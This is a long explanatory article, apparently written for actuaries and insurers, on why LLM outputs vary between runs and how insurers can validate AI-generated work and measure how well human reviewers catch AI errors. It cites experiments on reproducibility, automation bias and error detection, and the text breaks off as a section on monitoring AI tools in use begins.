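When a recalculation of the reserve sheet doesn't give 60, somebody has made a mistake. An LLM's answer can change without any mistake, mainly because the LLM picks words partly at random, the computer's arithmetic can vary slightly, users word their requests differently, and vendors change the model.

### Random sampling

An LLM's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) start out as scores, which a formula called softmax converts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives it in this form:

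P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum covers every token the model could choose, and T is a setting called the temperature. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the tokens with the highest scores. Suppose an LLM must complete the sentence "The reserve is 60 because of" and has only three options.

| Option | Score | Probability at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 0.2 |
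|---|---|---|---|---|
| growth | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
| delays | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% |
| inflation | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | under 0.1% |

At a temperature of 1, two runs would pick the same option 51% of the time. At 0.5 they would agree 77% of the time, and at 0.2 almost always. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the option with the highest score instead.

Users can't always set the temperature to zero to make a model's output more repeatable. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that GPT-5-mini, for example, has no temperature setting that they can change. OpenAI has offered a seed setting, so users could save the seed as actuaries do with simulations, but according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) the company warns that identical requests may still produce slightly different outputs over time.

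### Numerical differences at temperature zero

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds the result to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

LLMs do an enormous number of such additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, traces most of the variation at temperature zero to the way vendors process requests in batches. Batch size depends on how many other customers are using the service at that moment, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the size changes. An identical batch would give the same result, but customers can't control whose requests are processed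 with theirs.

To measure the effect, the company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times, so two people who each ran the request once would have had less than an 8% chance of getting the same text. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Because an LLM generates each token based on the ones before it, a single difference can change everything that follows.

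Thinking Machines then rewrote parts of the software so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the software slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. An insurer that runs an open model on its own machines may accept the slowdown, but one that buys access from a vendor depends on the vendor to offer the fix.

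*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that, at temperatures above zero, the numerical differences mattered most for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all for those near 0 or 1. A figure that an LLM copies from a clear table should therefore be less affected than its choice between two plausible explanations.

*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) supports the same conclusion. Khatchadourian and Franco ran five models on financial tasks, for a total of 480 runs. Models that turned questions into database queries gave stable results even at a temperature of 0.2, but when they answered questions about banks' annual filings at that temperature, only 25% to 75% of the outputs matched. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical outputs every time, while a model with 120 billion parameters did so in only 2 of 16 runs (12.5%). They conclude that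 small models suit regulated work better, but 16 runs per condition and five models that differed in much besides size are limited evidence for that. Both also work for IBM, which makes one of the two perfectly consistent models.

### Wording and vendor updates

Even a perfectly repeatable LLM may answer differently when a question is reworded. In the March 2026 bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, Mitch Stephenson, who works on model governance at Fannie Mae, describes asking two LLMs for the key sources on AI governance in actuarial work. Claude listed 23 sources but left out the American Academy of Actuaries' paper on generative AI. When he reworded the request, Claude included that paper but left out the International Actuarial Association's governance framework. A reader who saw only one list would have had no reason to think anything was missing.

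Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) ran a larger test in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*. They asked each model 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times in the original wording and 30 times in each of five rewordings, which produced 5,400 answers in total. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how closely the lists matched. Average similarity was between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1.

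That result is reassuring, but the method makes the models look slightly more consistent than they are. On this scale, two answers whose lists have nothing in common still score 0.5. The researchers also averaged the 30 answers to each rewording before comparing the rewordings, which removes much of the variation that someone who asks only once would face.

Vendors also update their models, sometimes without telling customers. Hatzesberger and Nonneman advise insurers to specify an exact model version, record it with every output and rerun a fixed set of tests after any change. Without such a record, it is hard to say why an answer has changed. Stephenson got different results from the same request at different times, and either an update or ordinary sampling could have caused this.

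### Variation is different from error

Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, because Queens is part of New York City. Much of the variation in LLM output is like this, and insurers don't need to remove it. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that variation between runs matters only if it affects the process. If an LLM drafts a reserve report, the phrasing can vary as long as the figure of 60, the method and the reasons stay the same.

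Khatchadourian and Franco count a difference between two outputs as factual only if the outputs cite different sources or contain numbers more than 5% apart. That tolerance is too wide for some actuarial figures. An insurer whose reserves are three times its capital would lose 15% of that capital if those reserves turned out 5% too low.

A system can also be wrong in the same way every time. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran each model five times on questions like those in a project management exam. No model's score varied by more than 1.6 percentage points between runs, but the paper warns that "low variability should not be confused with correctness". An insurer that chose a small model for its perfect consistency could make this mistake. If the model confuses a holding company with its insurance subsidiary, as some small ones did in the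 test on annual reports, it may return the wrong company's rating every time.

Repeating a request and taking the most common answer helps only with errors that vary from run to run. Suppose an LLM reads 80% of documents correctly. If its errors fall at random on each run, at least three out of five runs will be right 94% of the time. But if it always misreads the same 20% of documents, the majority answer will be right only 80% of the time, however many times it runs. Every run will also produce the same wrong answers, and that consistency could easily give a reviewer false confidence.

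### Which validation steps break

Recalculation loses most of its value as a test of AI output. A validator can calculate how much two simulations should differ, but she has no formula for doing the same with two explanations of the same reserve. She could run the request many times to see how much the answers normally vary, but she would first need a way to measure the difference between two texts.

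Sensitivity tests take many more runs when the same input can produce different outputs. In these tests, the validator changes one input and checks that the result moves by the right amount. If she raises year 2's payments from 120 to 121 in a repeatable model, the reserve should rise from 60 to 60.5, and one calculation with each input is enough. Now suppose that an LLM reads notes from the claims department and recommends the growth factor, and that its recommendations for the same notes vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. If she edits the notes in a way that moves the average recommendation by 0.02, she needs about 100 runs with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. She should also test edits that ought to make no difference, such as swapping two paragraphs, but nobody can list all of them.

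Benchmarks are harder to find for AI-written explanations. A validator can compare the reserve sheet with a separately built model, but a written explanation often has no single right answer. Researchers therefore tend to measure how similar the text is to a reference answer. Similarity can miss what an actuary cares about. For example, "The reserve should fall because claims now settle faster" and "The reserve should rise because claims now settle more slowly" are worded similarly but lead to opposite decisions.

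A second LLM may not be an independent benchmark, because two LLMs that agree may have learned the same mistake. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tests 19 models on jobs that involve retrieving and changing data in other software, and estimates that they come from only about seven independent training pipelines.

The method is also harder to review. A reviewer can challenge the factor of 1.5 in the reserve sheet, but an LLM's answer comes from billions of numbers set during training, and she can't point to one of them as the assumption about claims. If she asks the LLM for its reasons, she gets more generated text to check. She can still examine everything around the LLM, including its instructions, the documents it receives and the rules for using its answers.

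Dave Ingram, the managing editor of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute's bulletin, wants to restore a method that people can review. He proposes that the actuary set out every reasoning step in advance, let the LLM carry out one step at a time, and ask at least one substantive question before allowing the next. This would leave a full record for a validator to examine. He doesn't report any test of whether the method also makes the answers more accurate.

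### Testing the output instead

Even if validators can't check how an LLM reached its answer, they can still measure how often its answers are right. To do this, they need a test set, meaning cases for which people have already established the correct answer.

*Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 635 invented applications for small-business insurance. The model must accept, reject or refer each application to a human underwriter according to a 143-page rulebook. A team of people reviewed the answer key. Setting the temperature to zero removed most of the randomness but not the errors, and GPT-5.2 on its own got 77.6% of the decisions right. A system of three agents, which looked up rules, searched for missing facts and checked the logic, got 86.5% right.

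| Type of application | GPT-5.2 alone | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all the rules | 96.9% | 100.0% |
| Openly breaks one rule | 84.3% | 81.9% |
| Requires several facts to be combined | 70.1% | 78.0% |
| Lacks a fact that is available elsewhere | 80.3% | 88.2% |
| Lacks a fact that is not available anywhere | 56.7% | 84.3% |

Each type makes up a fifth of the test set, and the overall scores depend on that mix. If 80% of an insurer's real applications met all the rules and 5% fell into each of the other types, GPT-5.2 alone would get about 92% right, but it would still make the wrong decision in 43% of the cases where it should have asked for help. Insurers therefore need test cases that resemble their own business and separate results for each type.

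Validators also need to run each case several times. Wan and colleagues gave every model five attempts at each job. The best and worst models were only 7 percentage points apart when one successful attempt was enough, but 44 points apart when all five had to succeed. A validator who reran each case until it worked would miss most of the difference in reliability between models.

*Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) reports two margins of error, one for differences between its five runs and one for the small size of its test set. More runs would narrow the run-to-run margin, but only more cases would make the score a better guide to cases outside the test.

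Someone also has to write rules for scoring the answers, which is difficult. Wan and colleagues point out that a simple text search would reject "48,210" if the answer key said "48210", and would accept a correct number that appeared by coincidence. Their scoring program ignores differences in format and traces key figures back to the data they should have come from. They tested that the program would reject a blank answer, accept the correct one and reject a version of it with corrupted evidence. A reviewer who tried to fool the program still found six flaws, all of which they fixed. An insurer that relies on automatic scoring would need to validate the scoring program as well as the LLM.

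A common solution for free text is to have an LLM score it. Jeff Heaton of the reinsurer RGA, another contributor to the March bulletin, compares this to "asking the fox to watch the hen house", but he finds it useful. He asked an LLM twice for a one-sentence summary of the underwriting concerns in the same medical file. It then rated the similarity of its two summaries at 7 out of 10, partly because one omitted that the patient did not smoke, which could greatly affect the price of life insurance. When he instead asked for a table of conditions with standard medical categories, the score rose to 9 or 10. The narrower request reduced the variation, and a table is also much easier to check than a sentence.

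When an answer is supposed to come from a document, validators can check it against that document. Arun Paul of the reinsurer SCOR has an AI tool extract the key terms of reinsurance treaties and asks it for page numbers so that he can check the terms himself. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests how well LLMs can support medical claims with word-for-word quotes, which a program can search for in the source. The search catches invented quotes but not genuine ones that fail to support the claim, such as a sentence giving last year's capital ratio when the claim is about this year's.

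### How much a clean test proves

If an LLM's true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that it extracts 100 figures without an error is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. A validator who sees 100 correct extractions can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. At that rate, an insurer that extracts 10,000 figures a year could still have about 300 wrong. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the validator would need about 3,000 trials without an error.

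The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs on the same document usually are not. In the test on annual reports, each LLM's 60 correct capital ratios came from only three reports. If the 60 attempts were independent, the error rate would be below about 5%. But if success depends mainly on the report's layout, the test is closer to three trials than to 60, and three successes can't rule out an error rate of 63%. Wan and colleagues had the same problem with repeated runs in the same simulated environment. Treating those runs as independent would have understated their margins of error by about half.

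Errors can also accumulate when a system works through many steps. If each of 20 steps is 99% reliable and the steps fail independently, all of them will succeed in about 82% of runs (0.99²⁰). That is close to the worst case of 80%, which occurs if no two steps ever fail in the same run. If the steps always failed together, the figure would be 99%.

Wan and colleagues found that failures cluster. On average, the models succeeded at 93% of single tasks and 74% of 20-task chains, excluding chains that none of them could complete. Success on the long chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the separate tasks' success rates. In 77% of the failed runs on these chains, the agent did the work correctly and went wrong only when it delivered the final answer. Multiplying the rates gives a reasonable, cautious estimate, but the validator has to test the whole chain to find out how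 often it works and where it fails.

### If the LLM writes the code

Actuaries can avoid many of these problems by having the LLM write a program instead of answering directly. The saved program gives the same result every time, so validators can recalculate the result, change the inputs, compare the program with another model and read the formula. They do the same for programs written by people, who would not write identical code twice either.

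Hatzesberger and Nonneman's translation study supports this argument. Their AI agents translated a 198-line chain ladder program from the programming language R into Python ten times. The variable names, structure and comments differed each time, but every version passed all 14 tests and produced the same total reserve, 15,316.34. The agents also translated a harder program, which simulates a range of reserves, ten times. They sometimes needed several attempts to fix errors, four in one case, but all ten final versions passed the program's 15 tests.

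The researchers wrote the tests in advance and hid the expected values from the translating agent so that it could not copy the answers into the program. Ten successes out of ten are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. This matters much less for code than for an LLM that calculates reserves directly, because an insurer can validate the one program it will use without having to trust later translations.

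The argument works best when someone already knows what the program should produce. Someone translating a program can check the results against the original, but a developer writing a new calculation may have nothing to compare with. Igor Nikitin and Jose Sanchez, who run an actuarial software company, describe such a case in the March bulletin. Sanchez added a benefit to a pension model for the surviving spouses of members who die before retirement. He wrote most of the code himself in six hours. The next day he did it again, leaving as much as possible to AI tools, and it took eight hours, even though he now knew exactly what the code had to do. The AI tools' calculations were often "almost right", which Nikitin and Sanchez consider more dangerous than obviously wrong because such errors can survive a review. This was one developer and one task, and newer tools may do better, but a validator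 would still have trouble catching any error that looks plausible.

Tests also cover only the situations somebody thought to include. Hatzesberger and Nonneman warn that translated code can pass every test and still contain errors in parts the tests don't cover. A reserve program might work correctly until an insurer recovers money from a third party, which makes a payment in the table negative. Human programmers make such mistakes too, so validators have ways of looking for them, but validators will have more code to examine if LLMs make it cheaper to write.

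Results are repeatable only while the insurer keeps the same program. If an actuary asks a chatbot for a new reserve calculation every quarter, each one comes from a new model that nobody has validated. A saved program that calls an LLM while it runs, for example to read claim descriptions, can also give different results each time unless someone stores the LLM's answers. And a repeatable program can still use a bad assumption, as the reserve sheet does if the claims department has started paying claims faster.

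### Text, judgements and agents

Some work can't be turned into a fixed program. An LLM that drafts the commentary for this quarter's reserve report will write new text about new figures next quarter. Saving the old text provides little evidence that the new text will be right. A test set can show how often such drafts contain errors, but somebody still has to find the errors in the draft the insurer is about to use.

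Insurers can often separate the part of a judgement that needs an LLM from the part that doesn't. In one example from Richardson and colleagues, an insurer accepts grocery shops only if the grocery area is under 5,000 square feet. An applicant writes that the shop has 12,000 square feet and uses the front half for groceries. An LLM can extract those two facts, and an ordinary program can then calculate that the grocery area is 6,000 square feet and reject the application. Validators would need statistical tests only for the extraction. Separating the parts doesn't help when the rule is vague, as when an underwriter has to decide whether a business seems well run.

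Agents are the hardest to validate because they choose their own steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes agents that reach the same outcome each time from agents that also take the same path, and notes that varying paths make compliance audits harder. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) examines whether financial agents' recorded steps match when their decisions do. An auditor who finds two different paths to the same decision still has to establish that both were acceptable.

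Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much the paths vary. He gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times per model, or 1,140 runs in all. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The details they entered into those tools varied more, with a similarity of 0.69, and fewer than 5% of the final messages matched exactly. Of all the runs, 77% were correct. Where the order of tools was most consistent, 90% were correct, compared with 61% where it was less consistent. Variation in the details was not clearly related to success.

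This suggests an easy-to-check warning sign, since a validator can compare the order of steps without knowing the right answer. But the link partly reflects how the study scored runs. Yagubyan marked a run as wrong if the agent failed to use a required tool, and leaving out a tool also changes the sequence. The study also used older models, and none of its tasks was actuarial. It makes no difference whether an agent searching for a contact types "Alice" or "alice", but the details in a pension valuation might include the valuation date or the mortality table, and a change in either could alter the result.

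Saving an agent's code doesn't fully solve the repeatability problem. A validator with the saved notebook from Mark Spong's mortality study could rerun the agent's final regression, but she would not learn whether the agent would choose the same regression again. To find out, she would have to give the agent the same data and request several more times and compare its conclusions.

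## How well human review catches AI errors

Tests can't find the errors in a particular draft, so somebody has to read each draft before the insurer uses it. The actuarial profession usually says the reader should be an actuary.

The Actuary Magazine's *Actuarial Judgment Elevated* (2026) points out that a professional body can sanction an actuary who signs off on bad work but can't sanction an algorithm. A qualified actuary can also ask whether a result is reasonable given the underlying risk, and whether she would be comfortable explaining it to a regulator.

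Five actuaries on an SOA expert panel made a fuller case for peer review. Poon Affat (2026), who moderated the panel, summarises the discussion in *Actuarial Mindsets for Leading in the AI Era*. The panel argued that actuaries should produce work that another actuary can examine and judge, even when no written standard covers the situation. "I relied on the AI" is not an adequate answer, whether the reviewer is a friendly colleague or somebody looking for faults. The panel thought peer review had become more important because employers may hand actuaries AI output and expect them to sign it. It gave no figures for how many errors peer review catches.

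Suppose an LLM writes in a reserve report that the reserve of 60 reflects slow payment of claims. To check that sentence, a reviewer needs the payment records, the claims department's notes and a record of what the LLM did, such as whether it took the 120 from this year's table or from an old report. She also needs enough time to check these sources, and she has to be able to estimate the reserve herself, or she won't realise that faster payment would make 1.5 a poor factor. The cells in the reserve sheet show the steps of the calculation, but somebody has to deliberately save the steps behind an AI draft.

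Dave Dillon, the SOA's president, turned these needs into questions for executives. In the May bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, he asked what evidence a team could offer, beyond the AI output itself, to a regulator who wanted to know why the result deserved trust. In the Society of Actuaries Research Institute's July bulletin, he listed questions that he expects executives, clients and regulators to ask routinely:

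- Did the team use AI in this work, and how?
- What data went into the AI system, and what prevented improper disclosure?
- How did the team validate the output, including any code or written conclusions?
- What human review took place, and what documents support the final recommendation?

A team could truthfully answer the last question with a signed checklist, even if its reviewers missed most of the errors. Dillon separately advises companies to measure error rates and rework, which would come closer to showing whether the review works.

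Dave Ingram, who sat on the expert panel, is more sceptical. He wrote in the July bulletin that having a human in the loop "is not a real control process" and compared it to reading a flight log after the plane has landed. The comparison goes too far for a draft report, because a reviewer can still stop the report before anyone relies on it. But the value of the review depends on how many errors the reviewer notices, which researchers can measure by planting errors and counting those that reviewers find.

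### Experiments on professionals

Most of these experiments come from medicine. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit the drafts before "sending" them. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, as Medical Economics noted, yet 75% considered the drafts safe.

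This is a fair guide to how actuaries might treat AI-drafted emails and routine commentary, which are also short, fluent and numerous. It is a poorer guide to how they might review a reserve report, because they usually have more time and can trace the figures to a source.

A second experiment tested whether training protects people against AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

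| | Correct advice on all six cases | Wrong advice on three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with correct advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

The physicians had the facts of each case, just as an actuary has the claims data when reviewing a growth factor from an LLM. The trial suggests that access to the sources isn't enough to catch errors if the reviewer has already seen a plausible answer. It can't show how much the course helped, because everybody took it. It also can't show whether the physicians would have done better without AI.

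An experiment on management consultants did include a group without AI. According to *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), consultants who used AI on one task finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. Consultants work with business data and written briefs, so their work is closer to an actuary's than a physician's is. However, the researchers deliberately chose a task that looked ordinary but that the AI handled badly, so actuaries should expect a smaller loss of accuracy, or a gain, on tasks that AI does well.

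Experience offers some protection against bad advice. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
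|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still got more than half of the ratings wrong. Rating a mammogram is a judgement with no calculation to redo. The closest actuarial equivalent is choosing an assumption, so these results are less relevant to checking arithmetic.

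Reviewers do much better when finding errors is their whole task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a test with 200 radiology reports that researchers had seeded with common errors, such as omissions or confusing left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior ones caught 80.0%. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, two residents caught about half, while more senior colleagues caught between 69% and 94%. The readers didn't have to resist an AI recommendation, so the higher rates may partly reflect an easier task.

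Errors were common in all the experiments on wrong AI advice that give a count, affecting 4 of 18 drafts, 3 of 6 cases and 12 of 40 mammograms. An actuary whose AI tool is wrong 2% of the time would see about 49 good drafts for every bad one. She would meet errors far less often than the people in these studies, so she may well become less watchful than they were.

### What helps reviewers

A record of the AI's work seems to help reviewers a great deal. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) had an AI system carry out a research project on proteins and write a paper about it. The researchers then planted errors that misrepresented the results and gave eight people an hour each to review the paper. Four received the paper and the code, while the other four also received a full record of the project and an AI "audit agent" that could search the record and answer their questions.

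| Average per reviewer | Paper and code | With record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The reviewers who had only the paper and code reported 21 problems in total, and just one matched a planted error. Some of the other 20 may have been real errors that the researchers hadn't planted.

This experiment is the closest to reviewing an agent's mortality study like Mark Spong's, where an actuary would receive a report and a notebook of code. It suggests that an actuary who spent an hour with those two items could have very little chance of noticing that the report misstates a result. An actuary who has done many mortality studies might do better, and each group had only four people. The second group received both the record and the audit agent, so the result can't show whether the record alone would have been enough.

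Another test by Queen and colleagues does separate the two. They gave AI auditors 50 claims from the system's research, 25 of which they had falsified. They scored the auditors from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines the share of false claims found with the share of accusations that were correct. The best auditor scored 0.97 with the record and 0.27 without it. AI auditors evidently review poorly without the record, which matters to any insurer planning to have one LLM check another's finished report.

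Omissions are especially hard for reviewers to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a lawyer can look up a citation that appears in an AI-written document, but nothing in the document points to a precedent the AI missed. On this view, the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. Litvak's tests of AI reviewers partly support this. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), he planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were passages Litvak had deleted. He didn't count false alarms, so it's unclear how many more of them reviewers would face if they combined several systems.

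People may be better than machines at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. A reviewer who knows what belongs in a document can notice when it is missing. For example, an actuary who remembers that the claims department hired staff in year 2 will look for that in the reserve report, while one who starts from the draft may never think of it.

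Fox and colleagues found that AI reviewers did little better than chance when asked an open question about whether a medical note left anything out. The reviewers improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript of the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and 3% of the complete ones, and another flagged 37% and 6%, respectively. Both versions missed most of the notes with omissions.

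Actuaries could easily work in the same order by listing what a reserve report must mention before they open the AI's draft. The experiment tested only AI reviewers, so the benefit for people is a guess, but making the list first would also give an actuary her own view before she reads a fluent draft.

Asking the AI to explain its answers is a less promising remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently make people defer less to AI and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify. Page numbers and links to the data are therefore likely to be more useful than an explanation.

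Ingram's method of letting the AI do one step at a time also moves the review earlier. Ingram and Yeung (2026), in *Control, Collaboration, Augmentation*, compare this method to supervising a trainee. A reviewer who catches a wrong growth factor as soon as the AI proposes it doesn't have to find its effects in a finished report. But a 20-step task needs 20 reviews, and a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in the first 15 may stop looking closely.

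### More output and less time to check it

AI can make review harder simply by producing more work to review. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI outputs a month | 500 | 1,500 |
| Outputs with an error (2%) | 10 | 30 |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 60% |
| Errors let through | 2 | 12 |

Output triples, but the number of errors that get through rises sixfold, from 2 to 12. If the reviewers still caught 80% of errors, only 6 would get through. To keep the number at 2, they would have to catch 28 of the 30 errors, or 93%.

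The drop from 80% to 60% may look pessimistic, but it could easily be worse. Suppose the reviewers have 250 hours a month. That gives them 30 minutes for each of 500 outputs, but only 10 minutes for each of 1,500. Lijo uses a formula from search theory for the chance that a reviewer finds an existing error within V minutes:

chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error. A reviewer who catches 80% in 30 minutes has a κ of about 18.6 minutes. In 10 minutes she would catch only 42%, and 17 or 18 errors would get through each month. To catch 60%, she would need 17 minutes per output, so the team would need about 427 hours. The table therefore describes an insurer that has already increased its review time by 70%.

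The same model shows when a check is worth the time. Let R be the minutes it takes to fix an error now and c the minutes it takes to deal with one that gets through. Checking saves time only if the share of outputs with errors is above κ/(c − R). If R is 30 minutes and c is 100 hours, that threshold is about 0.3%, or one output in 320. The threshold would be much lower for a signed reserve, where a mistake could have far more serious consequences.

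When the AI's error rate is above the threshold, a reviewer who minimises total time keeps checking until the share of outputs with an undetected error falls to the threshold. That final share is the same whether the AI was wrong 2% or 5% of the time. A more accurate AI therefore saves her time, but it doesn't reduce the share of errors that reach users until it is good enough not to need checking. Making errors quicker to find also reduces that share. If page references halved κ, it would drop to about one in 640.

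All this assumes that the reviewer knows how often the AI is wrong. If she thinks the error rate is 0.2% when it is really 2%, she will conclude that checking isn't worthwhile, and all ten errors in the first 500 outputs will get through. Lijo tested a similar misunderstanding with an AI reviewer that checked drafts of nine figures each against company filings. When he gave it a tenth of the true error rate, it checked seven fewer figures per draft than when he gave it the true rate. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none under the true rate. People might not react as sharply, but an insurer that tells staff its AI tool is "99.8% accurate" should have good evidence for the number.

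Pressure from clients may also reduce the time for review. Dillon asks executives what will happen if AI cuts a task from half a day to an hour, and whether clients will quietly start to expect faster delivery. If a deadline allows only for the hour it takes to produce a draft, it leaves no time for what Shane Leib calls "verification debt", the extra work of proving the result is right.

Insurers can measure their own catch rates by planting errors in some drafts, counting how many the reviewers find, and removing any they miss before anyone uses the drafts. If the reviewers find 40 out of 50, the true rate is probably between 66% and 90%. That range is wide, but it's better evidence of how well reviewers catch errors than a signature showing that a review took place.

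### How junior actuaries learn to review

Actuaries have traditionally learned to spot errors by making them. Aree Bly, a former consulting actuary who now trains professionals, gives an example in the July bulletin. As an analyst, she often ran a model that had worked on earlier products and got results that made no sense. After hours of failed fixes, she would go back and ask what problem she was trying to solve. AI now does more of this work. It helps junior actuaries produce more, but Bly warns that the results can be technically correct without making actuarial sense, which leaves senior colleagues to catch the problems.

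A junior actuary who builds a reserve sheet by hand may pick the wrong factor and learn from a colleague that claims are now settling faster. One who asks an LLM for the sheet gets the figures, 1.5 and 60, straight away and has no reason to ask about the claims department. Both may be reviewing other people's reserves ten years later, but the second may not have learned to check for changes in how claims are settled.

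If future reviewers have the job titles of experienced actuaries but the judgement of inexperienced ones, they may resist wrong AI suggestions about as poorly as the junior radiologists in the mammogram study did. That study doesn't show that using AI in training causes this weakness, because it compared radiologists at different career stages at a single point in time. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes the same worry about young doctors and notes that many of the warnings come from opinion pieces and surveys.

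Some members of the SOA's expert panel thought the worry was premature. One "would be surprised" if AI could already do so much of new actuaries' work. Junior actuaries made only light use of AI in Alaimo's 2025 survey, which supports this view. The panel also recalled commutation functions, tables that once shortened hand calculations for life insurance. These tables stayed in the actuarial exams long after computers had made them impractical, and the profession kept growing after entry-level calculating jobs disappeared.

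That comparison is only partly reassuring. When a computer replaces the tables, an actuary still has to choose the method and the assumptions, so beginners keep practising those choices. They may practise less with an LLM, which can suggest both. The panel also acknowledged that some practising actuaries already run data through models they don't understand, a weakness that AI didn't cause.

The proposed remedies mostly try to give juniors back that practice. Dillon suggests that they do some basic exercises with "AI off" early in their training. He also wants them to "curate and defend" their work by presenting results live and answering questions. Bly would have them extend an AI-assisted analysis without going back to the AI, and watch senior actuaries explain what makes them take a second look at a result. One panelist wanted to bring back "the Excel actuary", who has time to work things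 out slowly by hand.

A live defence would quickly show whether a junior knows why the factor is 1.5, but it is less clear that defending her own work would teach her to find a wrong factor in somebody else's report. Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on actuaries. In medicine, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on AI's limits and then used an app with a built-in chatbot. Such a short exercise can show how students behave with a chatbot, but not whether practice without one makes them better reviewers years later.

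Insurers could test whether spending the first year of reserving without AI affects how well actuaries catch errors. They would randomly assign new recruits to work with or without AI for that year, and later have both groups review the same reports with planted errors. If one group caught 60% of the errors and the other 70%, each group would need to make about 360 attempts to find an error for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 planted errors per person, that is at least 18 recruits in each group, and more in practice because one person's attempts are not independent. Few insurers hire that many new actuaries in a year, so several would probably have to run the experiment together.

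## How AI systems are monitored once in use

Reviewers can only look for AI errors if they know somebody used AI. The inventory should record this, but insurers designed it for models like the reserve sheet, which has one purpose and one owner. A general-purpose assistant may have hundreds of purposes, and everybody in the department uses it.

### Listing the tool, the prompt or the use

An insurer could quickly list the assistant once, as a tool, but no single risk rating would fit, because the same assistant tidies up meeting notes and suggests growth factors for reserves. Validators would waste time on the notes if the rating were high, and nobody would look closely at the factors if it were low.

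Listing every prompt would make the inventory too detailed. If 40 actuaries each send ten requests a day, the inventory grows by about 8,000 entries a month, and nobody will use most of those prompts again.

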